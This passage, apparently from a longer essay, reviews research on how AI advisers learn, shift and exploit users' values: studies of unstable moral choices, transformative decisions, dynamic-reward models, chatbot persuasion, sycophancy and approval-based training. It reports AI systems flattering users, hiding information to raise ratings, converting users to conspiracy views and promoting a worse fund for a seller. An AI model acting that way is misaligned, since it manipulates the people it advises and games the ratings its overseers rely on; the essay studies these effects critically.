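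Less wealth at 60 doesn't prove that the advice was worse, because holding fewer shares also means taking less risk. In Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane points out that men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk, so some variation in the advice may be reasonable, though there is no clear benchmark for how much. The simulation shows what would happen to people who followed the advice but doesn't estimate how many would.

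The gap for financial literacy is harder to defend as respect for people's preferences. A person who never mentions shares may dislike risk, or may not know what a share fund is. If the model responds to both with cautious advice, it treats a lack of knowledge as a value. The same could happen with the job offer if someone writes only about rent and their partner because they don't realise they could negotiate the salary or the start date. Before the assistant concludes that they want a safe and settled life, it should tell them they could negotiate and ask whether that would change their decision.

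## Values that change over time or through the decision itself

A value profile describes a person as they were when they supplied the information for it. The person with the job offer may put their relationship first in March and their work first in September. An assistant with both answers has to work out whether the person's values changed or their answers just vary from day to day. The decision itself can also change someone's values. If moving for work makes people care more about work, the move could look wrong beforehand and right a year later.

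### How often people reverse their answers

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how steady people's moral choices are over several days. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many years of life they would gain and how many children depended on them. Each session contained 60 pairs, with up to three days between sessions. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

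On average, people reversed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when nearly every detail favoured the same patient, and more often when the details conflicted. People who took more details into account also reversed more often. People tend to ask for help when their considerations conflict, so an adviser should expect unsteady answers.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the effect was small. They then compared the 147 people who were steadier than the median in both their answers and their models with the 153 who were less steady in both. When models were trained on one person's answers, error rates were 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an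 early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. In three of four tests, models of the less steady group got worse as time passed.

Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable. If someone answers the same question differently 20% of the time, no model can predict all their answers, even one that has learned their values perfectly. The group sizes don't show how common unstable values are, because a median split always puts about half of people on the less stable side of each measure.

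### Learning one's own mind, or noise

People whose answers were steady relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and picked one detail to finish faster. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but both would produce the same choices.

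The people who were unsteady in both ways kept using many details and changed the importance of each one considerably between sessions. They may have answered carelessly, not yet formed a view, or judged each case separately. They answered faster than people whose answers varied but whose models stayed similar, which suggests less thought. But across all participants, slower answers went with slightly more reversals, so an assistant can't identify careless answers by their speed.

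Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone and recommend asking people for their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests the same limitation, since a change in someone's choices can come from a change in what they want or in how they choose.

The study used imaginary patients and lasted at most about two weeks, too short a time for most people's moral outlook to change, so it probably measured noise more than how values develop. An assistant could treat the 6 to 20% as a rough guide to how much answers vary when nothing important has changed.

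### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that having a first child is usually both.

Paul's argument uses a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Before that, she could not know whether seeing it would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks people without children are in the same position about having a child. The usual method of rational choice requires at least a rough value for each outcome, which they cannot get. If they decide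 by imagining what having a child would be like for them, they cannot rationally choose either to have one or to stay childless.

Paul argues that people can't learn what having a child would be like by asking parents, just as nobody can learn the taste of Vegemite from a description, and that looking after other people's children is too different from having one's own. A cautious rule, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case, doesn't help either, because the person would have to know how bad each worst case is. Paul accepts that someone might guess the value of having a child correctly, but thinks a lucky guess does not make the choice rational.

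The comparison with Mary may prove too much, because people can have good evidence that they will dislike something without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never broken a leg has good reason to avoid it. Paul could answer that this person has felt other kinds of pain, but most people considering parenthood have also lost sleep, loved someone and been responsible for something fragile. How well they can predict parenthood from those experiences is partly an empirical question. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a collaborator, Xie, survey expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether the parents feel they learned something they could not have learned otherwise.

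Even a perfect forecast would leave another problem. Suppose someone could predict how they would rate each life out of 10, both now and after either choice:

| Whose values | No child | Child |
|---|---|---|
| The person now | 6 | 4 |
| The same person as a parent | 3 | 9 |
| The same person after staying childless | 7 | 3 |

Suppose a person's present values favor staying childless. If they have a child, they will rate that life 9 and a childless life 3. If they don't, they will rate their childless life 7 and life with a child 3. They will be glad of either choice, so asking "Will I be glad I did it?" can't help them decide.

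A decision can also change a person's preferences so that they would regret either choice. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. An assistant that tries to minimise regret has no basis for recommending either option to this person.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

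Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the draft of a book published later, proposes treating a person as a group made up of their selves at different times. The present self decides on behalf of the group and should give the others some say:

value of an option = Σ weight of a self × the value that self gives the option, summed over past, present and future selves

The weights sum to 1. Each option counts only the future self it would produce, so having a child combines the present self's 4 with the parent's 9, and staying childless combines 6 with 7. The two 3s in the table are not used. Bykvist also ignores such figures in his theory, because he considers how someone would have felt about a life they never led irrelevant.

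| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | No child | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The person should stay childless if their present self counts for more than half, and have a child if it counts for less.

Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short statement of the theory, suggests that people may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put them where they are now. Suppose this person spent their twenties saving for a family home, and would then have rated having a child 8 and staying childless 2. With weights of 0.1 for that past self, 0.5 for the present and 0.4 for the future, having a child scores 6.4 and staying childless 6.0. Without the past self, the same balance between present and future would favour staying childless.

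Pettigrew deals with Paul's problem by treating future values as another uncertainty. For example, the person might think there is an 80% chance that as a parent they would rate the life 9 and a 20% chance that they would rate it 2, which averages 7.6. With equal weights on present and future values, having a child then scores 5.8, below the 6.5 for staying childless. The person still needs a source for those probabilities, and Paul would object that other people's experience is evidence about the average parent rather than about them.

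People's values tend to adjust to their jobs, so choosing a career can change the values that guided the choice. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, but police work allows so little self-direction that it would frustrate her as she is now. As a police officer, though, she would probably come to value conformity even more. She would then fit that job slightly better than she would fit conservation work with her present values. Open for Debate cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. Moving to another city for work could have a similar but milder effect.

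The main objection is that the theory doesn't determine the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that rationality, on this account, requires only that they sum to 1. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Under the theory, whether he should sign depends on the weights.

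Pettigrew suggests that a person can reasonably give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to their present self, which favours signing. Burri responds with the example of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later want to give to charity. Following the same advice, she would commit to the portraits, though one could reasonably think her later values are better and deserve more weight. Pettigrew's theory allows that view, but only because it doesn't specify the weights. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

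The scores also have to be on a common scale, as with the candidate utility functions discussed earlier. If parents use higher numbers for everything, a 9 from the parent may mean no more than a 6 from the present self. With 6 in place of 9, staying childless would score higher whatever the weights. Pettigrew spends a chapter on ways to match the scales.

### What an assistant can add

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) considers whether an AI system could supply the missing figures, assuming that it draws correct conclusions from any data available. In easy choices, where the person could in principle rank the options alone, AI saves time and improves forecasts. In hard choices, where the options are on a par in Chang's sense, talking to a chatbot may help the person find a reason to commit to one of them, as long as they adopt that reason as their own. In transformative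 choices, Villiger argues, AI cannot make a rational decision possible.

Suppose an assistant knows how many baby videos someone watches and what they write about their friends' children. To predict from these facts how much the person would value parenthood, the assistant also needs a generalisation. It could draw one from other people's experience, such as that people who watch many baby videos tend to enjoy being parents. It could instead generalise from the person's own past, in which they may usually have enjoyed whatever they wrote about warmly, but nothing in that past resembles having a child. The two approaches may lead to different predictions.

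Villiger also considers a digital twin that simulates the person after they have had a child, which they could chat with to get to know their future self. But the twin would only imitate someone with that experience, and Villiger sees no reason to expect more from it than from a real parent who used to be similar to the person. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers were closer to a generic model's than to the person's own, which gives little reason to disagree with Villiger.

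Villiger's standard is strict. People accept forecasts based on similar patients when they choose a medical treatment, and someone considering parenthood could also learn a lot from similar people. But the assistant would have to choose the right evidence. It would be more useful to know how many parents and how many people who chose not to have children regret their choice, and what each group stopped caring about, than to know that most parents are glad they had children, because the person in the example above would be glad either way.

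Villiger points out that even an assistant that could predict everything, including how the person's values would change, could not determine how much weight the future self should get relative to the present one. This is a question about what the person ought to do, and data on how people turn out does not settle it.

### Dynamic-reward Markov decision processes

The builder of an assistant has to answer that question anyway, because a system trained to satisfy its users must measure their satisfaction at some point in time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what follows from each answer.

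They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step to earn a reward. It normally has one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, lets the reward function change. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ, which cover their preferences, beliefs and moods
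- A, the actions available to the AI system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to that step

The transition function T allows an action to change the person's values, θ, as well as the world, so the system needs a rule for which θ to use when evaluating each step.

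To see how much the rule matters, take the ratings from the parenthood example as yearly rewards. Suppose an assistant can either encourage the person to have a child, which always works, or do nothing, in which case they stay childless. Either way, the person's values change after the first year. Over ten years, with θ₀ for the cognitive state at the start, θ_H for the one at the end and θ_t for the one in year t, the totals are:

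| Whose values judge | What the assistant adds up | Child | No child | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The initial self | R_θ₀ for every year | 40 | 60 | Nothing |
| The final self | R_θ_H for every year | 90 | 70 | Encourages a child |
| The self at each moment | R_θ_t for year t | 85 | 69 | Encourages a child |
| All possible selves | Each self's total separately | Two of three selves object | | Nothing |

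Carroll and colleagues say that a rule rewards influence if every best strategy under it makes the person's values develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. In this example, judging by the final self and judging moment by moment both reward influence, because the assistant gains by making the person easier to please.

In Carroll and colleagues' own, less appealing example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees −100. But seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings, each taken at the time he gives it, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time. They also prove that, in simple cases where a person can change once and never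 change back, a system with a long enough planning horizon will always cause the change if the average reward afterwards is higher than the best available without it.

Judging by the final self is worse still, because it ignores Bob's original objection and makes converting him worthwhile even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can raise those ratings by giving a better answer, but also by flattering the reader or hiding information.

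Judging by the initial self protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep feeding him theories, and if he begins to lose interest, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The rule can even push people away from their starting values. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves that ambition keeps him writing poetry, although he would hate the life once he was living it.

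Shortening the system's planning horizon solves only part of the problem. A system that plans one step ahead has no incentive to spend months changing someone's tastes for a later reward. But it will still show clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the rule that every possible self must agree. Under this rule, the system may act only if every self the person could become considers the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This permits some influence, such as teaching a person something that every version of them would want to know. In Bob's case it permits nothing, because his two selves want opposite things.

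The rule also favors whatever would have happened without advice. If the person in the parenthood example would have had a child anyway, then as a parent they would rate having the child 9 and staying childless 3. The rule would therefore forbid any attempt to talk them out of it, even though they rate staying childless higher today.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Another rule judges each step by the values the person would have had without the system. It avoids some lock-in but can still push the would-be poet into a life he will dislike. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule based only on this kind of model will work everywhere. If "having a child" became "joining a cult" in the example, every number could stay the same, but most people would stop trusting the 9 because of how the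 new values came about, which the model doesn't represent.

### Governing influence instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that a system cannot avoid influencing its users, so designers should decide how it may do so. They cite research from psychology and economics to argue that people form preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions. The salary question that reversed the advice about the job offer is one example. They therefore reject the unanimity rule, because they think it is likely to recommend doing nothing in most real situations, and propose five constraints on how a system may change people.

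The table applies these constraints to encouraging Bob's conspiracy theories and to encouraging the person in the earlier example to have a child.

| Constraint | What it requires | Bob | The child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between the person's wants, goals, identity and values | Could pass | Could pass |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves afterwards | Passes | Passes |
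| Bounded influence | The person's values stay close to a baseline | Depends on the baseline and limits | Depends on the baseline and limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual beliefs that affect preferences do not become less accurate | Fails | Could pass |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Options stay open while the system is unsure what the person wants | Unclear | Probably fails |

Requiring reflective endorsement doesn't rule out harmful influence, because it judges the influence by the values the person holds at the end of the period. Requiring inner coherence can even encourage such influence. Someone torn between their work and their partner would feel less conflict if they cared less about their partner, so an assistant could meet the requirement by making them care less.

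Bounded influence is the most original of the five. At each moment, the system compares the values the person is expected to have with those they would be expected to have under a baseline. The constraint limits both the total over time and the size of any single shift:

Σ distance between expected values with the system and under the baseline ≤ B, summed over time, with each distance ≤ δ

Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the measure of distance and both limits, though they say that the right baseline depends on the setting and that in education it might be a human tutor. The result depends on these choices. Suppose we measure how much someone wants a child by subtracting their rating for "no child" from their rating for "child". The parent scores +6 and the person who stayed childless scores −4. If the baseline is no advice, each year as a parent uses up 10 points of the budget.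 If the baseline is a friend who would have encouraged them to have a child anyway, the assistant uses none of it.

The formula can also miss changes because it compares expected values, which are averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. An assistant that is equally likely to raise or lower someone's wish to move by 5 points uses none of its budget, although it will change the person either way. Averaging the size of each change, instead of the values, would fix this.

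Epistemic integrity does the most to protect Bob, because becoming a conspiracy theorist means believing false things. An adviser can also act on it directly, by correcting mistakes about pay or working hours before asking what the person wants. But people can change their values without making any factual mistake. For example, someone might become more ambitious after a year among ambitious colleagues.

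Kanwal and Tran are right that silence also shapes people, as the unanimity rule's bias towards the default shows. Their constraints are, as they acknowledge, mainly a list of what designers would have to measure and decide, and they report no experiments. They also suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence, which is sensible for advice. A chatbot that answers one question about a contract needs less supervision than one that somebody consults about their relationship every evening for years.

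### Keeping a profile up to date

An assistant can handle changing values reasonably well without settling the philosophical questions about them. It should date every entry in a profile and note the circumstances, as in "put security first in March, a week after redundancies at work". It should keep old entries when it adds new ones, so that the person can see the change and explain it. Giving recent answers more weight works well for someone who is learning what they want, but if someone's answers are noisy, their profile will change with every passing mood.

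Repeating questions helps to tell these people apart. Suppose that over a year an assistant repeats 20 questions within the same conversation, in different words, and another 20 after several months. If the person reverses three answers in each group, the delay made no difference, so there is no sign of change. If they reverse three within a conversation and ten after several months, something has probably changed, and the assistant should ask what. It should update the profile if the person says "I've realised I don't want to manage people", but not if they say "I must have been tired". Because people lose patience with questions, the assistant should repeat only those that could alter its advice.

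When someone's values may change, steps they can undo deserve extra weight. Suppose the person with the job offer values staying at 6.5, and living in the new city will turn out to be worth either 9 or 3 to them, with equal chances. A permanent move averages 6, so they should stay if those are the only options. But if the employer allows a three-month trial, they can keep the 9 if it goes well and return to the 6.5 if it doesn't. The trial averages 7.75, or 7.25 if doing it lowers the value by half a point, so it is better than either staying or moving permanently.

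A trial also provides the experience that Paul says nothing else can replace. But it may change the person's values, so before leaving they should list what would make them come back. If they later ignore the list, they can at least see whether the city turned out better than they expected or they now want different things.

Some decisions, such as having a child, can't be tried out first, and waiting is only partly reversible because fertility declines and job offers lapse. An assistant that always favours keeping options open will sometimes let the best one expire. For decisions like these, it should ask the important questions on several days and show how the options compare under the person's present values and under those they might come to have. In the parenthood example, it could tell the person that they would probably be content either way, and that the choice depends on how much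 weight they want to give the values they would come to have.

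## How an assistant can shift or exploit the values it learns

Talking to an assistant about moving to another city can, within ten minutes, change the values a person reports, even if the assistant recommends nothing. The move itself may also change their values, but over several years.

Rahman and colleagues gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one at a time, and asked them to write advice for the person facing each. The dilemmas were about a better-paid job in another city, a teenager whose stepfather wants him to study law, and a young man about to move away from a sibling he looks after. After each piece of advice, participants answered a different third of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

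For the second dilemma only, three groups of 50 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner", to leave the recommendation to the participant and not to argue for any value. A fourth group instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

The researchers then compared how much each group favoured personal values, such as achievement and independence, over social ones, such as security and care for others. Relative to the readers, people who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values by 0.43 points on the six-point scale with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points and were no longer statistically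 significant.

Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement values, such as achievement. People did not report caring much less about others. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on a leaning towards the values of Western, educated populations. But the chats took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading, so some of the effect may come from extra time spent thinking. Participants were advising strangers, and the effect could be larger or smaller when the dilemma is their own.

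Users' impressions of the chatbot did not reliably indicate who had shifted. Participants rated their chatbot on seven measures, including trust, likeability and intelligence, which together explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, a result that was not statistically significant. So an assistant can't tell whether it has influenced someone by asking whether they liked the conversation.

### Measuring values during the conversation that moves them

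A temporary shift matters a great deal when an assistant measures values during a conversation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system bases its advice on the two highest-scoring values, which in the earlier example were caring (0.8) and security (0.5). Suppose achievement is central to the decision, as before, but this person's score for it is 0.1.

Now suppose the assistant discusses the job for ten minutes before asking about values, and this raises the achievement score by 0.55, about the average shift in self-enhancement. Achievement then scores 0.65 and replaces security. The assistant would emphasise achievement in its advice because of a change it caused. If it saved the profile, it would keep emphasising achievement after the shift had faded.

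The shifted profile reflects the priorities active during the decision, so it may be a good guide to whether this person will accept the job tonight, but it is a worse guide to what they will care about next month. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, separately from it, or again later. An assistant could also record whether the person gave each answer before or after discussing the decision with it.

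The same problem affects profiles built from chat logs. In the study, people's written advice shared more of its main words with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The difference was 5 to 7 percentage points. If an assistant brings up "career momentum" and the user later writes about it, the assistant may count its own phrase as evidence of the user's values.

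### When the chatbot has a direction

The chatbots in that study had no position to defend, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested one that did. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. For four of the acts, a chatbot then spent five minutes trying to change their rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, a chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs.

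| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| A more lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None, neutral subjects (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes were still there two weeks later. Ratings at that point did not differ reliably from those given straight after the chat, although the paper's abstract describes the changes as growing.

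A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where very high or low ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral chats do not rule out this drift as the explanation for the change in ratings, because they covered a mixture of high and low ratings whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out.

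Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, and just as likeable. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence. They may be right, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it.

The direction in which the chatbot pushed people may partly explain why these changes lasted when the shift towards personal values faded within one task. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, and researchers could still detect its effects four weeks later. But Teng and colleagues also asked about the same eight acts again, so people could remember their last answer or the argument behind it, while Rahman and colleagues moved on to a new dilemma. Someone who discusses the same job offer every evening is also judging one case repeatedly, so the influence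 on them may last longer than Rahman and colleagues' results suggest.

### Sycophancy as a failure of value learning

An assistant can also change a person's view by agreeing with it. When the assistant is learning the person's values, this sycophancy can lead it to mistake a view it has reinforced for evidence of what they value. Suppose the person with the job offer begins with "My partner is being selfish about this." They may be tired, or trying the idea out. The assistant agrees, they say it again with more conviction, and the assistant records it as their considered view that the partner's wishes should count for little.

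Suppose the assistant initially thinks this person is equally likely, on reflection, to give their partner's wishes a little weight or a lot, and that such a complaint is three times as likely if they would give them a little. One complaint raises the probability of "a little" to 75%. If the assistant treats two more complaints as independent evidence, the probability reaches 96%. But once the assistant has agreed, most people would repeat the complaint whatever their considered view. The repeats are therefore almost no evidence, and the assistant's estimate should stay near 75%.

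The user may then adopt the view that the assistant too hastily attributed to them. The best evidence for this comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They first found that 11 models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

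The Decoder quotes one example, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up either to approve or to disapprove.

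In real conflicts, people who received approval felt 25% more in the right than those who received disapproval, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In imagined disputes, they felt 43 to 62% more in the right and were 21 to 28% less willing to make amends. A warmer tone made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human.

None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so the differences combine the effect of approval with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. This suggests an assistant can't avoid the problem just by withholding its opinion. Also, nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

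The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the assistant could ask how the partner would describe the disagreement before recording any judgement about them. It should also store the first complaint as something the person said at the start of a conversation, not as a settled value.

Sycophantic models may also encourage people to hand over more of their thinking. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) distinguish asking a model for a verdict ("Am I being unreasonable?") from asking it for considerations ("How might different people see this?"). In conversations from 1,015 people in a longer study, those who used sycophantic or biased models asked for verdicts, decisions and similar judgements more often. Few people may notice this. A group of 52 people who donated their chat histories underestimated how often they made such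 requests.

### Five days of personalised advice

Most of these experiments involved a single conversation with a chatbot that had little information about the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group's chatbot had no information about them. The second group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third group's received a description drawn from a long survey about their personality and life.

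| Outcome | Over the five days | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | Rose | None detected |
| Finding it competent and useful | Rose | None detected |
| Willingness to take its advice | Rose | Lower on the first day; the survey group then rose faster |
| Number of personal disclosures | Rose | Rose faster in the memory group |
| Comfort asking experts for advice | Fell without personalisation and with memory | Higher in the survey group than without personalisation |

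Most of the changes came with repeated use, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the person. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. However, everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so we can't tell how much their attitudes would have changed over that week without one.

The effects of personalisation are less certain. The results for advice and disclosures came from exploratory tests, meaning the researchers had not committed to them in advance. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, yet people were already less willing to take its advice. Its instructions to personalise, rather than anything it knew, may have put them off.

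The disclosure result is the most relevant to an assistant that learns values. People whose chatbot remembered them revealed more as the days passed, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other groups did. They may not have realised how much they were revealing. The chatbots in this trial had no reason to use that information against them.

### Separating manipulation from honest persuasion

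Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Good advisers also influence people, so an assistant's developer needs a way to tell manipulation from good advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. This definition covers much of the harm that manipulation does, but it is based on results rather than methods. It can therefore include an honest adviser who passes on a wrong figure by mistake, and it could miss a manipulative one who uses guilt to push someone into a choice that happens to suit that person.

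One way to judge the method is to ask whether it would still influence the person if they knew the relevant facts about their options and why the assistant chose those words.

| What the assistant does | If the person knew everything relevant |
|---|---|
| Points out that the distance would allow only two visits a month | The fact would still count, so this is honest persuasion |
| Tells someone who fears being a bad partner that good partners provide, because an employer pays it for each hire | They would probably discount the remark, so this is manipulation |
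| Talks mostly about the career because its training left it with that lean | They might want to hear more about the other side, so the influence is doubtful even though nobody intended it |

The second row is an example of the "weaponized empathy" that Yun and colleagues warn about. The third row resembles the thinking-partner study. The test doesn't settle this third case, because some participants might have welcomed the extra attention to their own interests and others might not.

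The test specifies full knowledge because people can remain persuaded after an ordinary disclosure. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Suppose fund A takes $1 from each payment and 5% of the final balance, while fund B takes $5 from each payment and 2% of the final balance. Before any gains or losses, someone paying in $200 at a time keeps $199 × 0.95 = $189.05 of each payment with A and $195 × 0.98 = $191.10 with B. Because both funds track the same index, B is better for this person however the market moves, while A is better for someone paying in $100 at a time.

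One fund was therefore better for every participant, whatever their attitude to risk. The chatbot promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random. Participants were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund than people who had no advice when the chatbot promoted it, and 29.3 points less likely when it promoted the worse one. Some participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, but this did not detectably weaken its influence. People paid to promote the same funds were less persuasive than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points for the better fund and 13.6 for the worse one.

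Nobody who understood the fees would choose the worse fund, so promoting it fails the test even when the customer knows about the bank's interest. The random draw also suggests a check for real advisers. A developer or regulator could keep the user and the options the same, change who profits, and see whether the recommendation changes, which would show that the adviser is serving someone other than the user.

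### What a seller can do with someone's values

The chatbot in the fund experiment knew nothing about its customers' values. Akbulut and colleagues summarise mixed evidence on how much such knowledge adds to persuasion. In one study, messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones and affected how much people would pay. In a large study of political persuasion, personalising the arguments had only a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and the rhetorical strategy.

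A seller can also profit from knowing someone's values without persuading them of anything. With one set of weights used earlier, including 0.15 for income, moving scores 0.61 and staying scores 0.59. The salary for the new job could therefore fall by 0.02 / 0.15 = 0.133 of the income scale, or about $6,700, before the two options tied. A recruiter who knew these weights could offer $63,500 instead of $70,000 and still expect the person to accept.

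The person is worse off because the recruiter knows their limit and they don't know the recruiter's, even though the recruiter has told no lies and the person's reasoning is sound. A test for manipulation might miss this, so an assistant also needs a rule against sharing a user's weights with anyone on the other side of a deal. The rule is hard to enforce if the company that runs the assistant also sells services to the recruiter.

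An adviser with a conflict of interest could also choose its questions for their effect on the recommendation. In an earlier example, asking the person what salary would make moving worthwhile drew their attention to money and reversed the recommendation. A neutral assistant could reasonably ask this alongside other questions. If an employer's assistant asks only this question, the resulting weights will favour the employer even if the person answers sincerely.

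### What approval ratings reward

An assistant can acquire harmful habits even if nobody pays for it to mislead users. Companies often train a preference model on people's ratings to predict which replies people will like, then train the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues showed that such a system can have an incentive to change its users. What it learns also depends on when people give their ratings.

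Suppose 70% of people initially approve of a chatbot reply that calls their partner selfish, and 60% approve of one that asks what the partner is worried about. A month later, a third of those who approved of the first reply have changed their minds, so its approval has fallen to about 47%, while approval of the second is still 60%. Training the chatbot on the initial ratings would favor the first reply.

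Sharma and colleagues looked for this pattern in real use. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to disempower the user. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user in some way. In some, the assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In others, it wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

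The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. One group of users who had sent messages drafted by the AI said things like "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users who still hold a false belief can't mark the assistant down for it, as they can for a message they regret.

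These ratings don't prove that users like being disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Someone in distress may give a thumbs up because the reply comforted them, and hardly notice that it also judged their partner.

The effect on training may also be weaker than the raw ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts with the help of an AI model and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting the replies that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so training on those scores would not remove the problem.

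Asking users to rate advice again after a few weeks would catch some of the regret that an immediate rating misses. For the job offer, the best time to ask might be after the person has talked to their partner. But a later rating won't reveal a false belief the person still holds, and someone who left their partner on bad advice may rate it well because they have come to value the life that followed. A company would also have to check what the assistant said against the facts, and compare the person's later values with those they reported before the first conversation.

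## Paternalism and who makes the decision

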